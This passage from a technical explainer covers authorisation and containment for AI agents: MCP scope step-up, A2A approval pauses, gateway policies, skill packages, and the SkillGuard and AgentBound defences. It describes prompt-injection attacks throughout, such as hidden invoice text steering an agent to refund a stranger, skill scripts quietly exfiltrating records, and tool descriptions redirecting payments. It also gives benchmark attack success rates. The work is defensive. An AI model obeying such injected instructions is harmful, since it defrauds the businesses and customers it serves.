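Let H be the set of scopes the client holds and R the set a call requires. The server allows the call when R ⊆ H. A client that replaces its scopes after each challenge ends up with H = R, so if two tools each need a scope that the other doesn't, it can never hold a token that works for both. A client that adds the required scopes to those it already holds ends up with H ∪ R. As long as the authorisation server grants the scopes requested, this client faces at most one challenge for each scope it lacks.

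The SDK may not have been at fault. Under the MCP specification at the time, servers were meant to list the client's existing scopes in the challenge along with the new one, so a client that copied the list would have kept its existing scopes. But MCP's own security guidance called for precise challenges, and the underlying OAuth standard defines the scope in a challenge as the one needed for the requested resource. WunderGraph's server followed the OAuth standard, while the client relied on the rule in the MCP specification.

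Soormally argued that the client should add the new scopes to the ones it already has. A server can identify the scopes each tool requires, but to list a client's existing scopes, it has to inspect the token and report earlier grants that have nothing to do with the refused call. WunderGraph added a setting that makes its server list the old scopes too, for clients that still replace them with the listed ones. It also asked for a change to the specification.

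MCP made that change in proposal SEP-2350, which is part of the July revision. Servers now name the scopes needed for the current operation, and clients request those scopes along with their existing ones. The old workaround will remain in use for a while, since SamMorrowDrums, who works on GitHub's MCP server, wrote in May that the server would keep listing existing scopes at least until the code editor VS Code combined the scopes itself.

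### Authority that only grows

The union rule stops the loop by never letting the client give anything up. If a session starts with scopes H₀ and meets challenges for R₁, R₂ and so on, then after n successful step-ups the client holds

Hₙ = H₀ ∪ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

This set can grow but not shrink. Suppose a supervisor approves the £40 refund at 9 a.m. The new token carries `refund:create`, which covers any refund, not just the £40 for invoice 8841. At 4 p.m., the agent reads an invoice containing hidden text that causes its language model to request a refund for a stranger. If the token is still valid, or the client has renewed it with the same scopes, the server will allow the call.

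Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that an agent keeps its earlier scopes because its task may run for a long time, across several systems, and require new privileges as the agent learns more. Approving `invoice:read` again after every refund would be tiresome. But leftover authority is also most dangerous in a long task, because the agent has more time to read something malicious while it still has those scopes.

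Nobody has settled when a client should drop the extra scopes it has gathered. One natural time is at a full new login, after the old token has expired and the client can't renew it. A proposed change to the Python SDK would drop them then. SamMorrowDrums compared MCP's SDKs in May and asked for a common rule to keep their behavior from diverging. SEP-2350 had no rule either way, and MCP's working draft still had none in late October.

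A smaller problem is that the union rule is worded inconsistently. According to one passage of the July revision, clients should keep scopes they were previously *granted*, but according to the step-up instructions, they should include scopes they previously *requested*. Suppose the supervisor refuses `refund:create`, and an hour later the agent needs a harmless new scope for exporting invoices. A client that follows the second wording will request `refund:create` again in the same consent window, and the supervisor may approve both.

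It helps to give clients few scopes at first. The specification recommends an initial set that covers only basic functions, and WunderGraph's own server starts clients with one scope for connecting, then adds others for listing tools, calling them and reaching particular data. But if a server's 401 response at the first login names no scope, the specification tells clients to request everything in a published list called `scopes_supported`. That list is meant to hold the minimum. If a company lists all its scopes there, the support agent will request `refund:create` at its first login, before it has looked up any invoices.

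The company could also use short-lived tokens for refunds, or leave refunds to the finance agent so the support agent never receives the refund scope. A server may require different scopes depending on a call's arguments, which could prevent the support agent from issuing large refunds. None of these measures revokes a scope once the job that needed it is done.

### A2A's pause for authorisation

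In A2A, if the support agent's message calls for a refund that it has no authority to request, the billing agent can pause the task by changing its status to this:

```json
"status": {
  "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-205",
    "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Refunding £40 on invoice 8841 requires approval." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The support agent then has to obtain the authorisation. The pause suits work that takes minutes or hours, because the task can wait while somebody finds the supervisor. It also lets her see the amount, the invoice and the job that led to the request, which are more useful to judge than a scope.

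According to a passage AGNTCY quotes from A2A's working draft, the protocol does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of her answer. Her approval might cover this refund or every refund in the task. It might expire in a minute or last all week, and she may be unable to withdraw it. The agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an A2A extension has to define these terms.

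The draft forbids an agent from treating the change of state as permission in itself, or from assuming that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task. If the support agent follows up with "and refund 8842 too", the billing agent can't reuse the first approval unless somebody has defined it to cover the second refund.

| | MCP step-up | A2A pause |
|---|---|---|
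| When it happens | Before the tool runs | At any point in the task |
| What the agent asks for | Scopes named in a header | Whatever the status message describes |
| Form of the answer | An OAuth token | Undefined |
| What the answer covers | Every call those scopes allow | Undefined |
| When it ends | When the token expires or is revoked | Undefined |

The way credentials are delivered also varies. Ghumare explains that a credential should travel over a separate channel controlled by the agent that asked for it, because every agent along the chain can read a credential sent in the messages. MuleSoft's gateway can pause A2A tasks in this way, but MuleSoft documents a format in which the client puts the access token in its next message. That may be acceptable between two agents on one company's network, but it is bad practice in a longer chain.

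AGNTCY has sketched a possible solution. Its sample credential names the person who gave approval, the chain of agents acting for her, the task's identifier, the permitted action and the specific resource. It also has an expiry time and is tied to a cryptographic key, so someone who copied the credential couldn't use it without the key. For the refund, it could permit `refund` on `invoice:8841` within one task, and that permission would end with the task instead of accumulating with others. AGNTCY doesn't yet issue such credentials or connect its own approval prompts to A2A's paused state.

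### Login security on live MCP servers

All of this depends on a sound login, and many public MCP servers have no login at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched two indexes of internet-connected machines and found 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not a real MCP server.

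| Protection | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Nearly 70% of these servers don't use OAuth, so they can't use the step-up flow. The 40.55% figure is probably less alarming than it sounds, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive behind them. But one was a company's customer database, mistakenly put online without a login, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

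The researchers then tested the OAuth logins on 119 servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The most common was in client registration. A client has to register an address where the authorisation server can send the code that the client exchanges for a token. Many MCP servers let clients register themselves automatically, and 114 of the 119 accepted any address from an anonymous client.

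An attacker could register their own redirect address and send a finance employee a link to the company's real login page. When she logs in and approves the request, the code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. If that token carries `refund:create` on the billing server, as it might, even a perfect scope check on `issue-refund` would let the attacker through. The attacker would also get any other scopes the login grants.

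Other flaws make a stolen code easier to obtain or use. On 81 servers, a client could skip or weaken PKCE, a check that ties the code to the program that started the login. On 72, the approval page didn't show where the code would be sent.

Zhou and colleagues found flaws in every server they tested, but that result can't be extended to all 2,428 servers that use OAuth. Because they couldn't test other servers at scale, they picked ones that allowed automatic registration, where the most common flaw was most likely to occur. They also had to leave out 316 servers that have strict enterprise access controls and may well be better run. They tested logins but didn't check whether servers compare a token's scopes with the tool being called, so the study gives no estimate of how many servers enforce scopes by skill.

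The study appeared in May, before the July revision of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists automatic registration of this kind as deprecated. Clients are now meant to identify themselves with a web address that hosts their details, which the authorisation server can check. The old method remains available for compatibility, and OpenAI's products still support it, so the flaw will persist despite the change in the specification.

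A second survey, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found in August that 380 of the 414 servers it audited, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, not 40.55%, because servers with fixed tokens also lack OAuth. Some of those tokens were predictable or even empty, so they gave little protection. Across a larger pool of 640 servers, *Exposed by Design* counted 687 tools that required no login and were advertised as able to run operating-system commands. Anyone who can reach one of those servers can run commands on it with an ordinary `tools/call` request.

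## How do gateways enforce rules written against skill names?

A company can put a gateway in front of the billing server and set rules in the gateway for which agent may call which tool. The gateway checks each call against these rules before passing it on, so the company does not have to rely on every server to check its callers properly. The rules are separate from both the agent and the server.

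The main reason to keep rules out of the agent is that its language model can make mistakes, and hostile text can steer it. The company could write "never issue refunds" in the support agent's instructions, but hidden text in an invoice might override them. Silverlock writes in Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary". Checks in the ordinary code of agents and tools are more reliable. However, they become hard to audit once they are scattered across many programs, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

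### Three ways to write the rules

All three designs below match the names of MCP tools, since A2A messages have no standard field for a skill's name.

The Kubernetes proposal defines a type of policy called XAccessPolicy, which has a working prototype. A rule matches the caller's identity and a tool name. The identity is either a Kubernetes service account, which is the account a program runs under, or an identifier in a standard format called SPIFFE. The support agent's rule would look like this:

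```yaml
rules:
- name: support-agent
  source:
    type: ServiceAccount
    serviceAccount:
      name: support-agent
      namespace: default
  authorization:
    type: Inline
    mcp:
      methods:
      - name: tools/call
        params: ["look-up-invoice"]
```

Here `params` holds tool names, not arguments, so a rule in this form can't limit the size of a refund. An agent can connect and list the tools without a rule, but the gateway refuses any tool call that no rule allows. If the company forgets to write a rule for the finance agent, that agent can't call any tools, and someone will soon notice. The proposal warns against using the policy in production and also discusses writing the same permissions as Kubernetes roles.

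A companion proposal, Kubernetes' *Dynamic Auth*, lets a rule contain an expression instead of a list, and the prototype supports this too. But each gateway defines its own variables, so a company that changes gateways may have to rewrite its expressions. For example, `request.path` includes a web address's query string in one gateway but not in another.

Agentgateway's rules are also expressions, in a small language for true-or-false conditions called CEL. The full billing policy takes two rules:

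```yaml
mcpAuthorization:
  rules:
  - allow: |
      jwt.sub == "support-agent" &&
      mcp.tool.name == "look-up-invoice"
  - allow: |
      jwt.sub == "finance-agent" &&
      mcp.tool.name in ["look-up-invoice", "issue-refund", "close-account"]
```

The value `jwt.sub` is the caller's name, taken from a signed token that the gateway has verified. Rules can also begin with `deny` or `require`. A call passes if no `deny` rule matches it, every `require` rule is true and, if the policy has any `allow` rules, at least one of them matches (Jausovec, 2026, *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway*).

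With no rules, agentgateway allows every call. With only `deny` rules, it allows everything they don't mention. If the company had only denied `issue-refund` and `close-account` to the support agent, the agent could call a new tool such as `write-off-debt` as soon as the billing server added it. Spelling mistakes are also more dangerous in a `deny` rule because they leave the tool open, whereas a misspelt name in an `allow` rule blocks a tool that should work, and somebody complains.

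*MCP authorization*, agentgateway's current documentation, states that these rules can't read a call's arguments, although Posta wrote in July that they could. To cap refunds at £50, the company would need either a separate policy on the route to the server that can read arguments or an outside program that inspects each call. Tool rules in Envoy AI Gateway, a competing product, can read arguments.

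AGNTCY calls its lists of tool names "task-based access control". Each rule belongs to a calling agent and either allows or denies the tools it lists. If a rule has a "Needs Approval" flag, the system holds the call, sends a notification to somebody's registered device and waits briefly for an answer.

The notification shows the caller, the program it is calling and the tool. A supervisor could see that the support agent is trying to use `issue-refund` on the billing server, but not whether the refund is for £40 or £4,000. Despite the design's name, AGNTCY acknowledges that the rules grant "standing authority", which applies to every job the agent does.

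### Two calls through the gateway

Suppose the company uses the agentgateway policy above and the support agent looks up invoice 8841. agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails* sets out the order of the checks:

1. The gateway validates the agent's token and reads the name `support-agent` from it. Without a valid token, the call would end here with a 401 error.
2. If the company has set up any programs to inspect arguments, they run now. This company has none.
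3. The gateway tests the call against the rules. The first `allow` rule matches.
4. The gateway forwards the call to the billing server and returns the invoice to the agent.

The agent then calls `issue-refund` for £40. Its token is still valid, but neither `allow` rule matches, so the call stops at step 3 and never reaches the billing server. The agent receives this error:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
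  "id": 2,
  "error": { "code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: issue-refund" }
}
```

The tool does exist, and the wording is deliberately misleading. Posta argues that "access denied" would confirm to an attacker that there is a tool worth attacking. He also prefers this kind of error to a bare HTTP 403 because many clients respond to a 403 by dropping the connection instead of trying another approach.

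The drawback is that the agent can't find out how to get permission, because it never receives the 403 challenge that would start MCP's step-up process and prompt it to request `refund:create`. That suits a support agent that should never pay refunds, but is inconvenient if a supervisor would sometimes approve one.

### Hiding tools from the list

An agent usually requests a server's list of tools before calling any, and the model chooses from that list. Agentgateway applies the same rules to the list as to the calls, so the support agent's list contains only `look-up-invoice`, while the finance agent's contains all three tools.

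Posta gives the example of a user who is allowed to use 2 of a server's 100 tools. Without filtering, the model gets all 100 and keeps trying ones it can't use. Filtering prevents this and keeps callers from learning about tools they can't use. A gateway that reads only headers can't filter the tool list, because it arrives in the body of the server's response.

One component can check permissions while another filters the list. In a design from Red Hat (2025), an authorisation service looks up the user's permissions, writes the permitted tools into a signed token and adds it to the request as a header. The MCP broker verifies the signature before it filters the list. This check prevents a caller from adding tools to its own list by forging the header.

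AWS overstates the benefit of filtering when it claims that this removes a whole class of risk because a model "can't attempt to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists". A model can learn a tool's name from public documentation or from hidden text in an invoice, or it can guess a name like `issue-refund`. The agent might also have fetched its list before the company withdrew a permission. Anyone who can reach the gateway, including an attacker, can write a `tools/call` request by hand without the list.

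Agentgateway checks every call again, whether or not the tool was on the caller's list. The Kubernetes prototype refuses forbidden calls but doesn't yet filter the tool list, which is less convenient but still secure. A gateway that filtered lists but let every call through would seem to work in a test with a well-behaved agent, but wouldn't stop an attacker. Jausovec recommends testing for this after every change by calling a hidden tool directly.

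Filtering also complicates caching. MCP's July revision stopped servers from varying their lists by connection, so that other software could store and reuse them. If a gateway filters by caller, the lists vary again, and a cache in front of the gateway would need a separate copy for each caller. Otherwise, the support agent might receive the finance agent's list.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

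Amazon's cloud division has sold a service of this kind on general release since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The policies apply at a gateway between agents and their tools, and customers can write them in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that each MCP tool becomes an action in Cedar, while the resource is the gateway itself. A condition can read both the caller's token and the arguments of the call. This rule, adapted from one in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, lets the finance agent issue refunds of up to £50:

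```text
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Billing___issue-refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"billing-gateway-id"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "finance-agent" &&
  context.input.amount_pence <= 5000
};
```

The username comes from the token, which the model can't alter. The model writes the amount, but the limit still holds because the server pays the amount in the call. Limits on some other arguments would be unreliable. For example, AWS's sample refund call includes a `reason`, "Defective product", and a rule that allowed refunds only for defective products would depend on the model giving the true reason.

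AgentCore denies any call that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. It also checks policies against the gateway's list of tools, so it can catch a misspelt tool name that agentgateway would accept as a valid expression. Automated analysis then looks for rules that conflict, that can never apply or that allow everything.

These checks can't establish that a rule matches what its author wanted. AWS's own example is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule is consistent, so there is nothing for the analysis to flag.

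Rules about arguments also affect the tool list. When an agent asks for the list, it hasn't chosen any arguments yet. As AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains, the gateway therefore shows a tool if the policy would permit some possible call to it. Let P(c, t, x) mean that the policy permits caller c to use tool t with arguments x. Then:

- c sees t in the list if P(c, t, x) is true for at least one x.
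- c may make a particular call with arguments x₀ only if P(c, t, x₀) is true.

So the finance agent sees `issue-refund` in its list, but the gateway refuses the call if the agent tries to refund £400. In AWS's example, the refusal is a tool result marked as an error that gives policy as the reason. The model can pass that reason on to the user, which it can't do with agentgateway's "Unknown tool" message.

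AgentCore's policies cover only tools, and the gateway always allows prompts and resources, the other two things an MCP server can offer. If the billing server also published invoices as MCP resources, any agent with access to the gateway could read them, even if no rule let it call `look-up-invoice`.

Customers can also make AgentCore's rules depend on earlier calls by writing policies in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. InfoQ (2026) explains that MCP's new headers identify the tool in a single call, while Dogwood can restrict the combined effect of a series of calls. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a share sale only if somebody approved the sale of the same shares, in the same quantity, within the past hour. The billing company could require a recent approval for the same invoice and amount, which is much narrower than a token that covers any refund until it expires.

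The history belongs to a session, and the client must generate the session's identifier and send it with each call. An agent that switched to a new identifier would lose its approvals, which is safe, but it would also reset its count toward a limit such as three refunds per session. The company should therefore set the identifier in ordinary code that the model can't control.

### Gateway, server or runtime

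A company can also put checks in the server or in the agent's *runtime*, the code that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Checks in each place have access to different information, and a call can bypass them in different ways.

| Where the check runs | What it can use | What it lacks | How a call can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The caller's identity, the tool's name and often the arguments | The conversation behind the call, and what the server does next | By another route to the server |
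| Server | The call and the company's own records | The original caller, if the gateway connects under its own name | Through another program that uses the same database |
| Agent's runtime | The conversation, and calls to tools on the agent's own machine | Calls made by other agents | Through any code that contacts the server directly |

The billing server is the natural place to check whether invoice 8841 belongs to the customer whose case the support agent is handling, because it has the records. A gateway could make that check only if it also had access to those records.

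The runtime can apply rules even when there is no tool call to check. agentgateway (2026) describes pairing its gateway with a Microsoft toolkit that runs inside the agent and can apply rules when the agent starts, receives input, produces output and shuts down. But a check in the support agent's runtime doesn't restrict other agents, and it may not fully control the support agent either. If the support agent can run shell commands, it might contact the billing server without using the runtime's tool-calling code.

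Silverlock combines checks in the runtime with network controls on where the agent can connect. If a bug lets a call past the runtime, the network controls may still block it. A mistake in the network rules doesn't give the agent any new tools.

*Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes gateway bugs, now patched, in which the call the gateway forwarded didn't match the policy it had checked.

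### If agents can still reach the server directly

A gateway can't enforce its rules on a refund call that the support agent sends straight to the billing server. AWS promises enforcement only for traffic that goes through its gateway.

To stop agents from bypassing the gateway, the company can add a network rule that lets only the gateway connect to the billing server. An ordinary endpoint rule like this was too coarse to separate the support agent from the finance agent, but it works here because only the gateway needs access, and it needs all three tools.

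The company can also have the server require a credential that only the gateway holds. In one of Jausovec's examples, a gateway handles calls to a documentation server and an operations server. The gateway attaches the operations server's secret token only to calls to that server, and the agents never receive the token. An agent that found the operations server's address still could not log in.

With a shared credential, however, every call appears to come from the gateway. The billing server cannot apply its own rule about the support agent, so if the gateway's policy is wrong, no second check will catch the mistake. Agentgateway can instead exchange the caller's token for a new one that is meant for the billing server and still identifies the caller, which lets the server repeat the check.

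### How quickly a company can withdraw a permission

Suppose the company decides at 3 p.m. that the finance agent must stop closing accounts. If the permission is a scope in a one-hour token issued at 2:50, and the server checks only the token, the agent can keep closing accounts until 3:50. In general, with this kind of check, the agent keeps a withdrawn permission for the time left on the token.

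A gateway that checks its policy on every call can apply a policy change to the next call, as AGNTCY points out. An exercise from the training site iximiuz Labs demonstrates this with another gateway, Pomerium. The learner blocks the tool `create_repo` by name and then removes the block, and both changes take effect immediately.

But a gateway that checks every call can still rely on outdated information. Suppose the company's rule allows `close-account` to any caller whose token lists the role `finance`. If an administrator removes the finance agent from that role in the company's login system, the agent's existing token still lists the role, and the gateway keeps allowing the calls until the token expires. To stop them at once, the company has to change the rule at the gateway, for example by denying `close-account` to that agent by name.

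Checking every call also requires the policy system to be running all the time. A server can verify a signed token by itself, using a stored copy of the issuer's public key. By contrast, Google Cloud's Agent Gateway can send each decision to a service the customer runs, according to Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*. If a service like this fails, the gateway has to either refuse calls that should go through or allow unchecked calls.

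In earlier versions of agentgateway, if the outside authorisation service was missing or misconfigured, the gateway skipped the check and let every request through. It now rejects those requests until somebody fixes the configuration. For the billing company, that would mean no refunds or invoice lookups in the meantime.

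## What limits a skill once it is running?

Once a skill is running, the limits on which files, databases and web addresses it can use come from the agent's logins, the settings of the machine it runs on, and any checks between the agent's language model and its tools. A gateway rule can decide whether a refund call reaches the billing agent, but it doesn't control what the agent then uses to pay the refund.

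If a skill uses fixed code to pay a refund, an engineer can read the code and give it a suitable login. A skill package gives the model written instructions to work from, so its behavior is harder to predict.

### Inside a skill package

Suppose the billing agent carries out `issue-refund` by loading a skill package named `process-refund`. The package is a folder, and its one required file, SKILL.md, starts with a short header:

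```yaml
---
name: process-refund
description: Checks an invoice for double payment and refunds the excess.
allowed-tools: Read Bash(jq:*)
---
```

Instructions in ordinary prose follow the header, and the folder can also hold scripts and reference files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads this material in stages. At startup, the agent reads the name and description of every installed package. When a request seems to match a description, it reads that package's instructions, then opens other files or runs scripts as needed to follow them.

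The model's context, which is the text it works from, includes a script's output but never its source code. A script could send the company's customer records to a stranger and return "No double payment found", and nothing in the context would show that the records had been sent.

Installing a package gives an agent no new privileges. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the package directs an agent that already has its session's files, network access and passwords. If the billing agent's session includes a database login that can read every customer's records, any command the agent runs on instructions from `process-refund` can read them too.

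### What `allowed-tools` allows

The Agent Skills specification defines the `allowed-tools` line as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", not as a limit on the package. Pandey and colleagues checked the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in September 2026 and found that the field removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. With the header above, the agent can read files without asking, and can also run `jq`, a program that extracts data from files. If the instructions also tell it to send the invoice to a web address, it can still try, subject to the usual prompt. Deleting the line would make the package more restricted, because the listed tools would no longer be pre-approved.

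Li and colleagues interpret the field differently, as a list of the only tools a package may use. In their reading, Claude Code applies this list, but Anthropic's software kit for building agents ignores it. Pandey and colleagues' reading has better support because it matches the specification's wording and Claude Code's documentation. On either reading, a company can't rely on the field to confine a package, because the specification doesn't require an agent to enforce it.

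The remaining prompts may not reach a person either, because on several of its plans Anthropic starts Claude Code in a mode where a classifier decides most of them. A company that wants firm limits has to set them in the agent's general permission settings, which, according to Anthropic, can specify what the agent may and may not do. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes this as running reusable packages under a policy that belongs to the agent, user or workspace. The package's author doesn't write that policy, which is a clear advantage. But if one policy covers everything the billing agent does, the agent can still reach the payment service while it is only looking up an invoice.

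### What published packages can do

Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 packages from two marketplaces for evidence of what each could make an agent do:

| Ability | Share of packages |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Use passwords or other credentials | 13% |

The first row matters most, because a shell command can do nearly everything in the other rows. Only 770 of the 6,061 packages with a readable header listed any tools in the `allowed-tools` field. Of those, 59% left out something the package could do and 39% listed something it didn't need, with some doing both. The `allowed-tools` field has no term for credentials.

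The field was never meant to list every tool a skill uses, so the 59% figure isn't evidence of widespread dishonesty. Omitting a tool is also safer than listing an unnecessary one, because the agent still asks for permission to use the omitted tool, whereas listing an unnecessary tool removes that prompt for no benefit. The figures depend on the researchers' own scanner, which uses a language model to read each package, and the researchers had no independent set of correct answers to test it against.

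Earlier studies of phone apps found the opposite pattern, with developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A skill package works just as well with an incomplete list of permissions, but a phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so its developer has a reason to request extra ones.

### One approval for every later version

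Suppose the company reviews `process-refund` in March and installs it. In June, an attacker takes over the author's account and publishes an update with a script that copies customer records. Li and colleagues point out that the approval is tied to the package's identity, not to the reviewed content, so the approval also covers the update. A rule that allowed `process-refund` by name would have the same weakness, since the name hasn't changed.

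A user's approval can be far too broad even for a skill's first version. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated a package presented as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning normal output to the agent. A user who approved the converter had also, in effect, approved file changes, downloads and network connections in every later session. An agent that runs scripts in an isolated environment exposes much less to such a package than one that runs them with all the user's privileges.

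A company can instead approve a particular version of a skill by recording its hash, a short code computed from the skill's files that changes if the files change. The SkillFortify tool, described by Bhardwaj (2026) in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, records this hash and checks it at installation. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a check when the agent loads the package, which would also catch changes made after installation.

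But an unchanged package can still run new code. Its script might download the latest version of a library, or its instructions might have the agent fetch a file from the web. In the marketplace survey, 2,830 of the 2,871 packages that declared dependencies on other software left at least one without a fixed version. A hash of the package doesn't cover that software, so the company also needs limits that apply while the package runs.

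### SkillGuard, step by step

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, propose giving each package a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs. The idea comes from Android, the phone operating system, where every app has one. A manifest for `process-refund` could look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "skill_metadata": { "name": "process-refund" },
  "permissions": [
    {
      "capability": "file.read",
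      "effect": "allow",
      "constraints": { "workspace_only": true }
    },
    { "capability": "external_api.call", "effect": "confirm" }
  ]
}
```

The package may read files in the agent's working folder, and may call an outside service if the user agrees. When the billing agent prepares to pay the refund, SkillGuard works as follows:

1. **Load the manifest.** When the agent loads the package, SkillGuard adds these permissions to the policy for the current session.
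2. **Map the call to a permission.** The agent tries to use its tool for contacting the payment service. Agents have different names for similar tools, so SkillGuard translates the call into its own vocabulary, here `external_api.call`.
3. **Check the policy.** Before the tool runs, SkillGuard looks for a matching permission in the session's policy and tests any constraints, such as the limit to the working folder.
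4. **Ask the user.** Because this permission is marked `confirm`, the user can allow the call once, allow such calls for the session, or deny it. Allowing them for the session keeps the manifest's constraints.

The check runs in ordinary code, through hooks that agents such as Claude Code provide for running a program before each tool call.

Shell commands need an extra step, because one command can read files, install software and contact a website. SkillGuard passes the command and any script it runs to a small, read-only agent, which works out the permissions they need. SkillGuard then checks those permissions too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

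In one example, a package for editing Word documents contains an added instruction to run `file_backup.py`. The script sends the document to an attacker, though its name suggests a harmless backup. SkillGuard blocks the script because it needs permission to post data to the web, which the manifest doesn't include.

This protection depends on the small agent reading the script correctly. If it overlooks the network request, the command runs, and SkillGuard does not separately block network access.

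### How well SkillGuard worked

Pan and colleagues first tested whether their list of permissions was broad enough. They took 1,260 packages from a marketplace, 20 from each of its 63 categories, and noted every kind of thing the instructions told an agent to act on, such as files, web pages or passwords. They found 1,408 of these "protected objects" in 784 packages, and the list covered all but one of the objects. The other 476 packages had no explicit instruction of this kind.

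That result shows the vocabulary has few gaps, but it may still be too imprecise, because a single category for files covers both an invoice and a customer's medical record.

The researchers then tested SkillGuard against attacks, using 50 packages from a public benchmark called SkillInject. Each had a safe version and versions with a malicious instruction. "Contextual" attacks disguise the instruction as part of the normal work, while "obvious" ones insert it bluntly. Three agents ran each kind of attack 50 times, with and without SkillGuard:

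| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded, without → with SkillGuard | Obvious attacks that succeeded, without → with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 |
| Total | 53 → 31 (35.3% → 20.7%) | 55 → 27 (36.7% → 18.0%) |

SkillGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Nearly all the improvement was on Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. So few attacks succeeded against Claude Code that its results provide little evidence of how well SkillGuard works, and some attacks failed there only because the agent couldn't finish the steps.

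The tests approved every request for a permission in the manifest, so an attentive user might have stopped more attacks. But the tests also favoured the defence, because two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the safe versions of the packages, and the attacker couldn't change them. On a marketplace, a malicious author could write both the package and its manifest, and declare the permission to post data to the web. A reviewer would have to notice that a document editor, for example, doesn't need that permission.

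SkillGuard also blocked some legitimate work. The agents completed 108 of 124 ordinary tasks without it and 100 with it, and Codex CLI accounted for all eight lost tasks. The checks increased token use by about 25%. Tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for.

### What the remaining attacks have in common

Many of the attacks that got through used permissions the package already had. One was an instruction for an email package to forward every message in the inbox to another address "for monitoring". The package was meant to send email, so its manifest allowed the necessary calls. Another was an instruction for a document editor to replace politically sensitive words, which requires the same permission to read and write files as any other edit.

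Pan and colleagues suggest listing the web domains a package may contact. This would stop `process-refund` from sending an invoice to an unknown website. It wouldn't stop the email attack if the malicious messages went through the same mail service as the legitimate ones, because they differ in the recipient's address. Likewise, a refund to a stranger can use the same payment service as a refund to the customer. To tell them apart, a check has to compare the recipient, invoice and amount with the company's records. The edited document is even harder to catch, because only somebody who knows what the user wanted can tell that the change is wrong.

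### AgentBound's limits on MCP servers

SkillGuard has to predict what a script will do. A container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules, can instead block a forbidden action when the script attempts it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to MCP servers on the user's own machine, where they often have all the user's privileges.

The researchers collected 16 uses of AI agents from published papers and matched each to the Android permissions it would need. They then removed permissions that make sense only on phones, merged similar ones, and added some for desktop computers, such as running commands and reading environment variables.

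Each server has a manifest that lists general permissions, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user narrows these to particular folders and web addresses. The container gives the server only those folders and blocks connections to any other address. Developers don't have to change the server's code.

Someone has to write a server's manifest before this works, so the researchers had language models draft manifests for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers and reported that 80.9% were correct, but most developers never replied, so that figure is based on about 21 verdicts. The researchers' comparison with manifests they wrote by hand for 48 servers is more informative. The drafts matched exactly for 28 of them. Most of the differences were missing permissions, which would break a feature of the server but not expose anything.

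Bühler and colleagues also tried AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their account of each case, it stopped eight, missed five and partly contained one that combined several attacks. One server was meant to look up places on Google Maps, but its code secretly built a different web address and contacted that instead. The attack failed because the container allowed connections only to Google's address. AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation and a few tenths of a second to server startup.

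AgentBound missed attacks similar to those SkillGuard missed. One server had a flaw that let an attacker insert commands into its database queries, and AgentBound allowed the queries because the server needed its database. Another server offered a clock that did nothing forbidden itself, but its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server.

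AgentBound's permissions also apply to a whole server, not to each tool. If the billing server's three tools run in one container, `look-up-invoice` can reach the payment service because `issue-refund` needs it. The container protects the rest of the machine from the billing server, but it doesn't separate the billing skills from one another.

### A proof that a package stays within its limits

Tests on a few dozen attacks can't show that others would fail. Bhardwaj instead offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, a package stays within its declared permissions.

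The model has eight kinds of resource, including files, the network, the shell and databases. A package has one of four levels of access to each:

NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN

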